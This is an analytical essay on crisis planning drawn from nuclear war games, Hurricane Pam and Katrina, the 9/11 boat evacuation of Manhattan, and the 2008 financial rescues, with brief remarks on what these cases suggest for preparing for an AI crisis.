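Paul Bracken, a political scientist who chronicled a major nuclear war game, argues that studying hypothetical cases is the only way to find where a conflict might get out of control. SAC initially took this view too. Three days after the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62, Power ordered war games to evaluate it, some run on a computer and others played by opposing teams of officers.

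Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) recounts that the Navy sent over the results of its own game in August 1961. Power thought the Navy's assumptions were unrealistic and complained that civilian organizations had seen secrets about American weaknesses, so he stopped his staff's team games before they were finished and had the material destroyed. The computer study survived. Its main findings were that enemy attacks on the bases would be the biggest cause of losses before launch and that keeping more bombers on alert would get more weapons to their targets.

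Proud Prophet, the game that Bracken chronicled, went much further. According to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, which Jones (2026) wrote for the Army War College's War Room, the idea came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run war games in the 1950s and 1960s. The game began on June 13, 1983, and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from all the armed services, the CIA and the State Department took part. One team played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The other used NATO's actual doctrine and a modified version of the SIOP then in force. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions in secret, while stand-ins played their parts in the room.

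The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, then invaded and used chemical weapons on NATO's airfields. When NATO's line began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team fired back, although American strategists had assumed that the Soviets would respond to a limited strike by accepting a ceasefire. Both teams explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. They used larger weapons on more distant targets until Weinberger, following NATO doctrine, ordered a full nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the game.

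Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected many strategic concepts as irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before an incoming attack lands. In Bracken's account, Weinberger's main lesson was that the government was unprepared for a crisis because it didn't understand how one would develop.

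This is decent evidence that the game changed the minds of two men who would have advised the president in a war, but the evidence that it changed policy is much weaker. Censors have removed the findings from the official report, so the story depends mainly on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. The War Room account says that information is scarce.

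Even if Proud Prophet changed leaders' minds, the war plan might not have changed. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a briefing the president received in 1982, the year before the game. Formally, he could choose to spare certain targets, such as capital cities, but military leaders had dismissed that option even though earlier presidential directives had asked for it. Showing that Proud Prophet altered the plan would require comparing the versions from before and after the game, which are secret.

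The New York Times introduced Langewiesche's *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (2024) with the claim that the game shows escalation "inevitably spirals out of control". Annie Jacobsen says much the same in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’*. One game cannot establish that escalation is inevitable. Games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly, which lends the claim some support, but nobody who played those had fought a nuclear war either.

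Americans played the Soviet team, so the game could not show what Soviet leaders would do. A simulated AI crisis has the same weakness when a person has to guess what the AI would do. The game could still bring together knowledge the government already had. The government's experts on Soviet war plans and the officers who expected a ceasefire could have disagreed for years without noticing, but in a game they had to act on their beliefs in front of each other.

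### What planners can learn without a war

Much of a nuclear war plan can be checked in peacetime. Crews can fly bombers and test missiles, and officers preparing the next plan, SIOP-63, could discuss whether to assume that 2.7% of missile warheads would be duds. Burke complained in 1960 that nobody knew where the Soviet missiles were, but reconnaissance satellites solved that problem about a year later.

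Planners could not test how a frightened government would behave, or whether a president's orders would get through. SIOP-63 offered as many as 4,000 courses of action, but according to SAC's own history, the communications needed to choose among them would probably fail in a nuclear war. More analysis did little to answer such questions. A secret committee had studied an imaginary nuclear war every year for Eisenhower, and by the late 1950s a CIA official complained that the results were always the same.

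Some corrections came decades late, when former Soviet generals told interviewers after the Cold War that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis, and so thought they needed the option of striking first. The SIOP's preemptive option would have confirmed their fears. American planners were preparing for an enemy whose behavior depended partly on their own actions, and they could not have learned this by inspecting their bombers.

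The plan did have one use close to what Eisenhower described. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist who had been working at the White House for about a month, argued during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that air planning needed review. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes his alternative, a small surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear forces that could reach the United States. Like SIOP-62, it was never tested in war. Kaysen's paper analyzed SIOP-62's targets, planning factors and limitations, so someone who had not done the planning could apparently use the results to start again.

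The joint staff lasted until the end of the Cold War, so officers from rival services kept working together. SAC therefore kept the experience that the executive reserve had lost, along with its own mistakes. Power told the Joint Chiefs in 1961 that the old guidance was good enough for the next plan, and officers from the Atlantic and Pacific commands protested that SIOP-63 would repeat the defects of SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs issued new guidance, but it still required a 90% chance of severe damage to many nuclear targets. A permanent staff is an advantage only if something corrects its mistakes, and in peacetime that requires an outsider with enough authority to get access to it, as Kistiakowsky had for a few days.

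Hanson thinks it is too early to do much about AI risk. He would have a few people study it now while everyone else saves their resources until things go wrong, then fixes them by trial and error. This is reasonable advice if the first failures are small. Nuclear planners could not follow it, because the first full trial might have left no chance for a second. AI developers will probably see many small failures first, which would give them evidence that SAC never had about the weapons it planned to use. But small failures may reveal little about a system much more capable than the ones that failed. SAC similarly learned a good deal about fire from the bombing of two Japanese cities, but almost nothing about how two nuclear powers would fight.

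## Planning without a single commander: Hurricane Katrina and the Manhattan boat evacuation

Hurricanes hit Louisiana often, so its emergency officials had the experience that the nuclear planners lacked. But no one person could command the response to a major hurricane. A flood in New Orleans would involve the mayor, the governor, a dozen or so parishes (Louisiana's counties) and a federal government that normally waits for a state to ask for help. Officials rehearsed such a flood in July 2004, and Hurricane Katrina caused one 13 months later. In New York on September 11, 2001, boats carried several hundred thousand people to safety from Lower Manhattan, although nobody was in overall command there either and no plan existed to clear the area by water.

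### The Hurricane Pam exercise

In 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. The near miss led state officials to ask FEMA in August 2000 to pay for a plan for a direct hit. The Senate inquiry into Katrina, in *Hurricane Pam*, recounts more than three years of delay before FEMA found most of the money, which it had to spend by the end of September 2004. Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but these planners had only weeks to prepare, so they held an exercise first and used it to write the plan.

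More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes and five volunteer organizations met in Baton Rouge from July 16 to 23, 2004. The contractor, IEM, gave them a fictional slow Category 3 hurricane, Pam, that dropped 20 inches of rain and left New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. IEM's president told the Senate that the company had predicted 61,290 deaths (Beriwal, 2006, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*), though the Senate inquiry gives the figure as 67,000. Participants worked in groups on search and rescue, shelter, schools, debris and other subjects. Two weeks later they had a 120-page draft, IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004), which carried a warning not to treat it as official policy.

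The draft had large gaps. FEMA had thought the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut pre-landfall evacuation from it. Witnesses said other studies and plans already covered that subject. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel. When a workshop took up transportation in July 2005, participants judged that part of the planning "less than 10% done". They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, while a FEMA transportation supervisor thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The organizers left command and control, security and communications for later workshops, but Katrina hit before those took place.

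### What officials used during Katrina

Officials used this plan during Katrina. Michael Brown, then FEMA's director, recalled that "the Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere". In the early hours of August 28, the day before landfall, staff at the federal coordination center searched the plan and found tasks that federal agencies had not yet addressed. FEMA also placed IEM's planners in the emergency centers to remind people what they had agreed to.

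Beriwal quoted a version of Eisenhower's maxim to the Senate ("Plans are useless; planning is priceless") and reported a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75% of the plan "to a greater or lesser degree". That phrase could cover a great deal, and she ran the company that had compiled the plan. Her comparison of the exercise with the real storm, as of January 2006, is more informative:

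| | Predicted for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| People who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Public shelters | 1,000 | 956 |
| People in shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 | More than 247,000 |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with more than 3,000 people missing |

New Orleans ordered the first mandatory evacuation in its history, and evacuation went far better than IEM had assumed, at least for people with cars. Beriwal largely credited accurate forecasts and news coverage, but thought that the death toll projected in the Pam exercise had also influenced officials. Her claim is plausible, though the exercise could only have helped by frightening people, since its organizers had dropped evacuation as a subject.

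The lower death toll is weak evidence that Pam saved lives. If deaths fell in proportion to the number of people who stayed, IEM's figure would drop to between 10,000 and 19,000, still far above the real toll even if all the missing had died. Katrina also moved faster than the invented storm, and the prediction may have been too high. FEMA had known since at least 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transportation. Federal, state and local officials all knew they would need buses, but the Senate inquiry found that no level of government had followed through.

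Rescue crews did use an idea from the workshops that participants called the "lily pad". A crew would drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more, while someone else took the survivors to a medical staging area. Beriwal estimated that boats and helicopters rescued between 65,000 and more than 100,000 people. Officials opened two of the three staging areas the participants had proposed, and almost 100,000 people passed through them. But the second leg needed ground transportation, and many survivors waited on dry land for days, some without food or water. They were still better off than on a roof, so the incomplete plan probably helped.

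Hospital patients fared badly for a similar reason. The third medical workshop ended five days before landfall, and on the morning of the storm an official emailed that nobody had finished planning how to evacuate patients.

The Pam exercise's shelter forecast was very close to the actual figures, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Louisiana agencies had opened shelters before earlier hurricanes and would presumably have done so without the exercise. The government's order of 200,000 trailers for evacuees is better evidence that the exercise influenced the response, because it matched the exercise's number exactly. No level of government had arranged enough additional shelters for people who had to leave after the flood.

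The participants had drafted a partial answer to the question of command, but no one had adopted it. According to CBS News, the draft allowed the federal government to send help before local officials asked for it. After the storm, White House officials complained that Louisiana and New Orleans had not given FEMA full control. People at a workshop can agree that the federal government should act first, but they can't bind a governor or a president. The House's Select Bipartisan Committee expressed its judgment in the title of its report, *A Failure of Initiative*.

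In July 2006, FEMA and the state took up the missing subject, evacuation. They walked through their procedures for another fictional storm, Hurricane Jasper, starting 120 hours before high winds would reach the coast (FEMA, 2006).

### How boats cleared Lower Manhattan

New York City's emergency operations center was at 7 World Trade Center. Kendra and Wachtendorf recount in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* that staff had to leave the center during the attack and that the building later collapsed. Officials closed the bridges, tunnels and subway. People who ran south from the towers soon reached the water.

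Ferries that had been bringing commuters into Manhattan began taking them away. "There was no one in charge yet," an operator named Imperatore recalled in Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour*, "so we just went ahead and did it." The Coast Guard called for all available boats at 10:45 a.m., and Mulvaney writes for History that boats had already been working for close to two hours. At least 150 vessels with roughly 800 mariners took part. According to Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* (2021), estimates of how many people they carried in about ten hours range from the South Street Seaport Museum's 300,000 to the Coast Guard's 500,000.

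Lieutenant Michael Day was the Coast Guard officer who did most to organize the boats. In an interview for the U.S. Coast Guard's *Attack on America* (2002), he said there had been no plan for anything like the evacuation. He brought the guidebook for OpSail 2000, a gathering of sailing ships the year before, because it listed helipads, ambulance areas and possible evacuation points. Then he boarded the harbor pilots' boat and found packed piers and badly overloaded vessels. He stationed people at the main piers to control loading, kept the tugs waiting near Governors Island, and called them in one or two at a time.

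Day thought trust was a large part of why this worked. The pilots dealt with the tug captains every day, and the captains held Coast Guard licenses. Day had spent eight months on assignment to the Port Authority, visiting companies around the harbor. He thought there was "probably only one degree of separation" between any two responders. But many of the groups involved had never worked together, according to a summary of Kendra and Wachtendorf's research grant on Grantome. A few well-connected people, such as the pilots, may have been enough to link the rest.

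James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, disaster researchers who reached New York two days after the attack, later interviewed 100 participants in the evacuation. They emphasize that the mariners knew their harbor well enough to see what people needed and start before anyone asked. Plans existed for OpSail and for a Staten Island Ferry accident, but most captains had never heard of them, which Kendra and Wachtendorf think gave the captains some creative freedom. They also argue that earlier preparation makes people better at improvising, because it warns them of likely pitfalls and keeps some things stable while others change. The two claims are compatible if the people who know the plans do the coordinating, as they did in the harbor. But interviews with participants in a successful evacuation can't show how often such improvisation fails.

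New York's mariners also had an easier job than the rescuers in New Orleans. The crossing was short, the weather was clear, and the roads in New Jersey were dry. Buses met passengers at a ferry terminal there, so tug captains didn't have to move them again. Boat crews in New Orleans often had to leave people on dry ground surrounded by floodwater, where they still needed transport out.

Some things did go wrong. When another damaged building collapsed, rescue workers rushed the boats and 25 to 30 firefighters ended up in the water. Ambulances waited at several landings for large numbers of injured people who never came. Donors sent so much that boats struggled to find room to unload, and Day walked past pallets of jeans and pet food.

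Day also said he had probably broken more rules than he had enforced in his whole career. He let a ferry with 350 people aboard run without a full crew and let boats transfer fuel on the water. He had tugs tow away a row of multimillion-dollar yachts to make space. When a city employee objected that refueling fire trucks at the site required a permit, Day cited a "hierarchy of laws doctrine" that he had just made up, and the employee left. Day took such risks partly because he trusted his admiral to back him.

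### The argument against command and control

In *Community emergency planning* (1994), the sociologist Russell Dynes argued that civil emergency planners had borrowed the wrong model from the military. He traced this habit to the idea that a disaster is a kind of enemy attack. Under this model, planners assume that disaster produces chaos and that a commander has to impose control on people who can no longer look after themselves. Dynes proposed planning for continuity, coordination and cooperation instead. In a disaster, people mostly go on being parents, nurses and bus drivers, and the planner's job is to help the groups they already belong to work together. He thought that new laws and technology often made planning more rigid and therefore worse.

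In *Research Based Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, E. L. Quarantelli, a colleague of Dynes, turned this research into ten principles for disaster planning and ten for disaster management. He thought good planners focus more on the process of planning than on the document. They base their work on how people behave in disasters, prepare for many hazards at once, and aim to coordinate resources rather than command them. He also warned that good planning does not guarantee good management, because the two are only partly correlated.

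Hurricane Pam meets these standards fairly well. It brought many agencies together, anticipated real problems and produced ideas that crews could use. Its failures mostly came later, when officials had to find buses and drivers, which supports Quarantelli's warning.

The Manhattan evacuation supports Dynes on how people behave. SSRC's *Strength of a City* describes the first response as mainly helpful and adaptive, and the escape from the immediate area as orderly. Day, however, repeatedly used the word "chaos" to describe the piers and the radio. Much of what he described was congestion, with too many crews trying to help in too little space, and a traffic controller was a sensible remedy. The rush for the boats when the later building fell was closer to what the military model predicts, and the crowd included firefighters and police officers.

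Dynes and Quarantelli helped found the Disaster Research Center, where Kendra and Wachtendorf did their work, so these are largely the views of one school of thought. Kendra said in the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016) that "a lot of disaster management can't be commanded or controlled", but this statement doesn't identify the parts that can be.

### The case for incident command

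Most American emergency services use the incident command system, which California firefighters developed after the wildfires of 1970. One commander, or a small group from several agencies, sets the objectives, and separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each supervisor directs only a handful of people. Everyone uses the same job titles, so a crew from another state can fit in quickly.

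Defenders of incident command reply to Dynes that it is not the rigid hierarchy he attacked. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large fire department that used the system and concluded in 2001 that officers could reshape it quickly and improvise within limits. Defenders can also point to the response at the towers. Pfeifer, the first fire chief on the scene, recalls in *Adaptive Resilience Emerges From 9/11 and the 15-Years Following* that he and his colleagues were establishing their command when the second plane hit. But the police had separate commanders, and the 9/11 Commission found that the two departments shared too little information. The commission recommended that emergency agencies nationwide adopt incident command.

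The Diplomat's *How the Coast Guard Evacuated Southern Manhattan on 9/11* (2014) credits on-scene leadership for the boat evacuation too. But Day reached Manhattan at about 11 or 11:30, when boats had been running for more than two hours, so the timing doesn't support giving his leadership most of the credit. He probably made the evacuation safer and faster from then on, though other captains kept acting on their own judgment, as Wachtendorf explained in UDaily's *Study focuses on 9/11 evacuation of Manhattan by water* (2006).

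In 2006, Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre compared the use of incident command in several disasters. They found that it worked best when its users already formed a community, when the demands were routine for them, and when few new groups appeared during the response. Fire crews at a large fire often meet these conditions, but the crews of the dinner boats, tugs and ferries in the Manhattan evacuation did not, and neither would a federal agency that first meets a city government during a flood. Formal command therefore seems to need the same earlier relationships that made the boat evacuation possible without it.

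### What can replace a commander

In New York, working relationships and knowledge of the problem replaced much of the command structure because each captain could see the task and had a boat. The captains could also work without waiting for anyone else, and an extra boat usually helped.

New Orleans needed somebody to hire 600 buses more than two days before landfall, when the storm might still have turned away as Georges did. Volunteers could not easily do this, because it takes a budget and an official who will accept the blame if the buses sit empty. Arranging resources and legal powers nearly always requires such a person, at least at the start. Draft options need one only in part. Boat crews could carry out their half of the lily-pad idea with their own equipment, but the other half depended on an agency that had not committed to it.

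Agreement on who decides is the hardest part of a plan to improvise. Day got by with an invented doctrine because the dispute was only about a fuel permit. A governor who doesn't want to hand over control to the president will check whether the law supports the claimed authority.

Hurricanes and harbors are also more familiar than an AI crisis would be. People can still misjudge a familiar danger. The House Select Committee on Katrina described Diamondhead, a Mississippi community built after Hurricane Camille, which flooded although people had presumed it was safe. In an AI critical period, people may not be able to see the danger at all. The most useful response may also be restraint, which is harder to get from volunteers than help. A captain who stayed home on September 11 did not stop other captains from evacuating people, but a company that keeps developing a dangerous system while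 its rivals pause could undo what they achieve, whoever is leading the response.

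## Planning without an enemy: the financial crisis of 2008

The officials who handled the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 worked full-time in finance ministries and central banks, and had centuries of earlier bank failures to learn from. But depositors and lenders, not an enemy, did the damage by trying to protect their own money, and they watched closely for signs of what governments were planning. The US Treasury drafted a rescue plan in the spring of 2008, and the British authorities had rehearsed a bank failure four years earlier. Officials in both countries understood much of the problem in advance, but they still lacked the legal powers to deal with it when the crisis came.

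### How a bank run does harm

A bank lets depositors withdraw their money on demand but lends most of it out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million. It has £10 million in cash and £95 million in mortgages, which would bring in only £70 million in a hurried sale. If most depositors stay calm, the bank can pay everyone. If they all withdraw at once, it can raise only £80 million, and the last people in line get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if the bank was solvent before the withdrawals began. The hurried sale also pushes down the price of similar mortgages at other banks, which gives their depositors a reason to worry.

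A bank can also suffer a run when other banks stop lending to it. Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, got more than 70% of its funds from banks and investors, compared with about 50% for British banks in general, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). When banks cut back their lending to each other in August 2007, Northern Rock began to run out of money and asked the Bank of England for help.

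On September 14, the bank announced that the Treasury had authorized an emergency loan. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of their deposits, within days. Although the loan gave the bank support, customers also learned from the announcement that the bank needed it. On September 17, the Treasury said it would guarantee their deposits. The queues disappeared, though customers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

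American banks have the same problem with emergency loans from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. World Commerce Review's *Can US banks have it all?* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, when banks were reluctant to borrow for fear of looking weak. *Trump administration reveals bank liquidity plan mirroring Biden's* (Roland, 2026) reports that officials are considering having banks place collateral with the Fed in advance. If sound banks did this routinely, it would not be seen as a sign of distress.

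Rescue plans can also change how bankers behave long before a crisis. In *Failure Is an Option*, Macey and Holdcroft argue that politicians would like to promise a healthy bank that they will never bail it out, but will always break that promise when markets are unsettled and voters are frightened. Bankers who expect a rescue can take bigger risks. Publishing a rescue plan would encourage them to do so, and they would not believe a published plan to let banks fail. Officials therefore have good reasons to keep such plans secret, but secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

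### The "Break the Glass" memo

When Henry Paulson became US Treasury secretary in the summer of 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. Swagel (2009), who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy from that December, describes the work in *The Financial Crisis*. Staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts, a government default and the failure of a large financial firm. Paulson was thinking of 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund collapsed. Many people, especially in Europe, expected hedge funds to cause the next crisis too, but Swagel thinks they were largely wrong. Paulson also revived a working group of the Treasury, the Fed and two market regulators, whose staffs were soon in routine contact.

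The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over the weekend of March 14, 2008, and the Fed financed its sale to J.P. Morgan. Phillip Swagel and another Treasury official, Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse, titled "'Break the Glass' Bank Recapitalization Plan". They wrote more than a dozen versions as they discussed it with the Fed, and Paulson brought it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, on April 15. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* compares the memo to a fire alarm behind glass, for use only in an emergency.

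The memo gave four options: buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee. It outlined a $500 billion fund, in light of estimates that American financial firms would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described the memo as ten pages with "No details just concepts."

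The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin obtained a copy of the plan. According to his description, which a blog reposted in *CNBC: Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013), the plan included warnings that buying bad assets would not guarantee that banks would lend again and would, on its own, do nothing for homeowners. Both points later made the public angry.

Paulson and Bernanke thought the memo reasonable but set it aside. All four options needed approval from Congress, and the economy was still growing. Swagel thought Congress would agree only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was about to collapse, and "by then it could well be too late." Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, also recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) a fear that a refusal by Congress would itself cause the collapse.

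That July, Paulson asked Congress early for help with a narrower problem. He wanted authority to lend to and invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. He told senators that if people knew he had a "bazooka", he might not have to use it. Congress agreed on July 30, but the companies' shares kept falling. Analysts working for the Treasury then concluded that both were deeply insolvent, and the government took control of them on September 7. The new authority could reassure people who feared a run, but it could not reassure those who correctly believed the companies were already insolvent.

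### From buying assets to buying shares

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, and the Fed rescued the insurer AIG a day later. Investors withdrew roughly $200 billion from money market funds, which many companies relied on for short-term loans. Treasury and Fed staff worked on responses late into the night of September 17. Swagel writes that the broader options were familiar from the spring. The next evening, Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy "mortgage-related assets". An interviewer later asked Kashkari whether officials had basically pulled that number out of thin air, and he said yes. They wanted as much as possible, and Paulson judged how much Congress would give.

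The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on September 29, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. Congress passed an amended version on October 3. It let Paulson buy mortgage assets, and any other financial instrument if he decided, after consulting Bernanke, that financial stability required it. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying mortgage assets would be enough and thought broad authority was important.

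The Treasury needed that authority within days. Buying a mortgage security from a bank adds to the bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, only if the price is higher than the value in the bank's accounts. If a bank values a security at $70 and sells it for $70, it has more cash but the same capital. If the Treasury instead spends the $70 on new shares in the bank, the bank's capital grows by $70. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending.

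Swagel had publicly defended the original plan, arguing that announcing it would raise the price of the assets. The Treasury would then be able to pay the new market price and still leave banks better off. He may have been right, but there were more than 20,000 mortgage securities to price, and advisers told the Treasury that even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December.

Treasury staff had done some work on buying bank shares, mostly on a plan to match private investment. By October hardly anyone was investing in banks, so the staff dropped the plan. Swagel recalls that work on new terms was "not far past the starting line" on Thursday, October 9, and was finished on Monday, October 13. The heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury that Monday and accepted the investments.

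The Treasury set aside $250 billion for the program. A bank could sell the Treasury nonvoting shares worth 1% to 3% of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The shares paid the government 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. The Treasury had no power to force money on a bank, so it offered generous terms. It also invited healthy banks to take part, so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as weak.

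Paulson abandoned the asset auctions on October 26, although the staff who had designed them thought they could now work. He announced the decision on November 12. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* reports that the Treasury had spent or committed about $350 billion by the time that paper was written, none of it through the auctions.

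### How much of the memo the Treasury reused

Three of the memo's four options led to serious work in the autumn, though not in the way its authors had expected:

| Spring 2008 memo | What happened by January 2009 |
|---|---|
| Buy bad mortgage assets | Congress approved it, staff designed auctions, and Paulson canceled them |
| Insure bad assets | The Treasury, the Fed and the federal deposit insurer guaranteed $306 billion of Citigroup's assets against losses |
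| Buy shares in banks | The Treasury invested $194 billion in 317 banks |
| Refinance risky mortgages | The Treasury did not do this on a large scale |
| Fund of $500 billion | Congress authorized $700 billion in two halves |

Five months before Lehman failed, the memo established that banks lacked capital as well as cash, and that the rescue therefore had to go through the Treasury. The Fed could lend cash, but only Congress could provide capital on this scale.

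Officials improvised nearly everything else, including the size of the fund, the terms of the shares and the staff to run it. Kashkari, whom Paulson put in charge, guessed he would need about a dozen people and had 140 six months later. The government also guaranteed money market funds and new bank debt, neither of which was among the memo's four options.

The debt guarantee may have mattered as much as the shares. In the week before October 13, the interest rate banks charged each other for one-month loans rose to almost 3.5 percentage points above a nearly riskless rate. The gap later fell to about one point. The government had announced the guarantee and the share purchases together, so we can't tell from the drop which one worked. Swagel cites a calculation that investors got most of their benefit from the guarantee.

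The officials would probably have thought of the same options without Swagel and Kashkari's memo. People in the markets were urging the Treasury to buy bad assets before the two wrote it, and in September economists publicly called for share purchases. The memo may have saved a few days of argument, which was useful because the whole share program was designed in ten days. But this account relies heavily on people who ran the rescue, and Swagel acknowledges that his own version will look defensive.

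### The British exercises

In Britain, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (the regulator) shared responsibility for financial stability. From 2004 they held joint exercises, and one of the first simulated a large institution running short of cash. They learned that nobody had worked out how to deal with an insolvent bank whose failure would endanger others, or who would do it. The exercise also exposed gaps in the laws protecting depositors, according to a parliamentary committee report (UK Parliament, 2009).

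The Financial Times reported in 2009 that during the exercise officials had picked out Northern Rock as the weak link and seen that its troubles could spread to HBOS, then the country's largest mortgage lender (quoted in the blog post *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004*, 2009). Government officials had insisted that nobody could have foreseen either failure. According to Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004*, the regulators confirmed that both banks were central to the exercise, but said its purpose was to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail. This is reasonable, since some bank has to fail in such an exercise, but it is a poor excuse because the exercise did find weaknesses that the authorities had not fixed.

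Officials did some preliminary work on the gaps. But the economy was doing well, and before 2007 the Treasury gave higher priority to other planning for financial crises. A committee of MPs later called its approach "leisurely", as reported in Public Finance's *Treasury rapped over Northern Rock*. In early 2007, the Treasury began preparing a consultation paper on failing banks, which it meant to publish that autumn.

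Some of the other exercises did have an enemy. IT World Canada reported that participants in a November 2005 exercise dealt with imaginary bombers and hackers, and Mondo Visione put their number at more than 1,000, from the three authorities and some 80 organizations. Finextra's *UK's financial sector survives bird flu test* describes a six-week exercise on pandemic flu that officials also ran with about 70 firms, so the presence of an enemy is probably not why they took some dangers more seriously than others. A better explanation may be that bombs and flu mainly require firms to keep working through a disruption, while planning for an insolvent bank means deciding who will lose money, and probably changing the law.

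### Northern Rock in 2007

On September 12, 2007, Bank of England executives told the Bank's oversight committee that the previous month had "proven the sense and strength of the tripartite framework", according to minutes that HuffPost UK quotes. The Bank had to support Northern Rock the next day.

The authorities had agreed in writing that the Treasury would make the final decision on emergency support, but critics still blamed the division of responsibility. In The Independent's *Tripartite regulatory system 'simply hasn't worked'*, Willem Buiter, an economist who had served on the Bank's interest-rate committee, said the arrangement "hasn't worked".

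After guaranteeing the deposits, the Treasury had few good options. British law treated a failed bank much like any other insolvent company, so depositors would have had to wait months for their savings. The Treasury and its advisers thought taxpayers might also lose £2 billion to £10 billion. Winding the bank down gradually was impractical because Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. The bank estimated that repaying everyone could take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases. A rehearsal that included the bank's staff might have revealed this.

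The Treasury could not nationalize Northern Rock either, because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one. It assigned a team to the problem in September 2007 while the company looked for a buyer. Every bidder had trouble raising money, and the Treasury judged the last two bids a bad deal for taxpayers. Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008, and the government took over the bank on February 22, five months after the run.

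### Whether experience and legal powers mattered more

Bradford & Bingley, another British mortgage lender, got into trouble in September 2008. Its case is probably the best test of whether good people with emergency powers would have managed without any planning. The law that Parliament had passed for Northern Rock covered any bank that threatened financial stability, and the National Audit Office judged it "crucial" to the Treasury's ability to act quickly. But officials had also been watching Bradford & Bingley beforehand, and they had already studied the options for Northern Rock. The comparison with Northern Rock therefore can't fully separate the effect of this experience from the effect of the new powers.

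The American evidence that legal powers matter is stronger. The Fed rescued AIG within a day because it already had the authority to lend. The Treasury used its own emergency fund to guarantee money market funds on September 19, but getting the new powers it requested took two weeks and two votes in the House.

Experience is harder to assess. Paulson had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs, but he favored the option that his staff abandoned within days of getting the money. Kashkari told Paulson in 2007 that he knew nothing about housing, but Paulson put him in charge of it because nobody else at the Treasury knew anything about it either. At 35, with about two years in government, Kashkari was running the rescue fund. The British Treasury had very few people with the right skills, and its Northern Rock team changed leaders twice. The National Audit Office recommended learning from civil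 and military contingency planning, where preparing to handle a crisis is a key part of staff training.

Planning was useful in the United States but probably not indispensable. In Britain, planners identified the missing powers three years early, but the Treasury did too little about them. Neither country had a bill ready. Officials can draft one without a vote or public support, although a leak could start the run they fear. The American request to Congress included a clause that barred courts from reviewing Paulson's decisions. The clause caused an uproar, and officials with more time might have left it out.

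### What the absence of an enemy changes

Unlike an enemy's commanders, depositors have no common aim for planners to study, but their incentives are fairly easy to understand, and a government can change them. The British guarantee ended the queues almost at once, whereas no promise of safety will stop an invading army. A guarantee works only if people believe it, and the public and the markets hear the same statements at the same time. Kashkari complained that the Treasury had "one microphone" for warning the public and calming the markets. Swagel thinks the warnings to Congress contributed to the sudden drop in spending that autumn, though he suspects it would have happened anyway.

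Unlike an invasion, the financial crisis had several plausible start dates. Credit markets seized up in August 2007. In January 2008, the former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told Paulson that this might be a once-in-a-century event. Bear Stearns collapsed in March, but conditions then seemed to improve for several months. In February, Treasury economists had predicted that unemployment would reach 5.5% to 6% by the end of the year, or 6.5% or more if markets got much worse. It reached 7.2%. Officials who wanted new powers had to wait until the damage showed that the powers were needed. Planners for an AI crisis could face the same difficulty, with or without an enemy.

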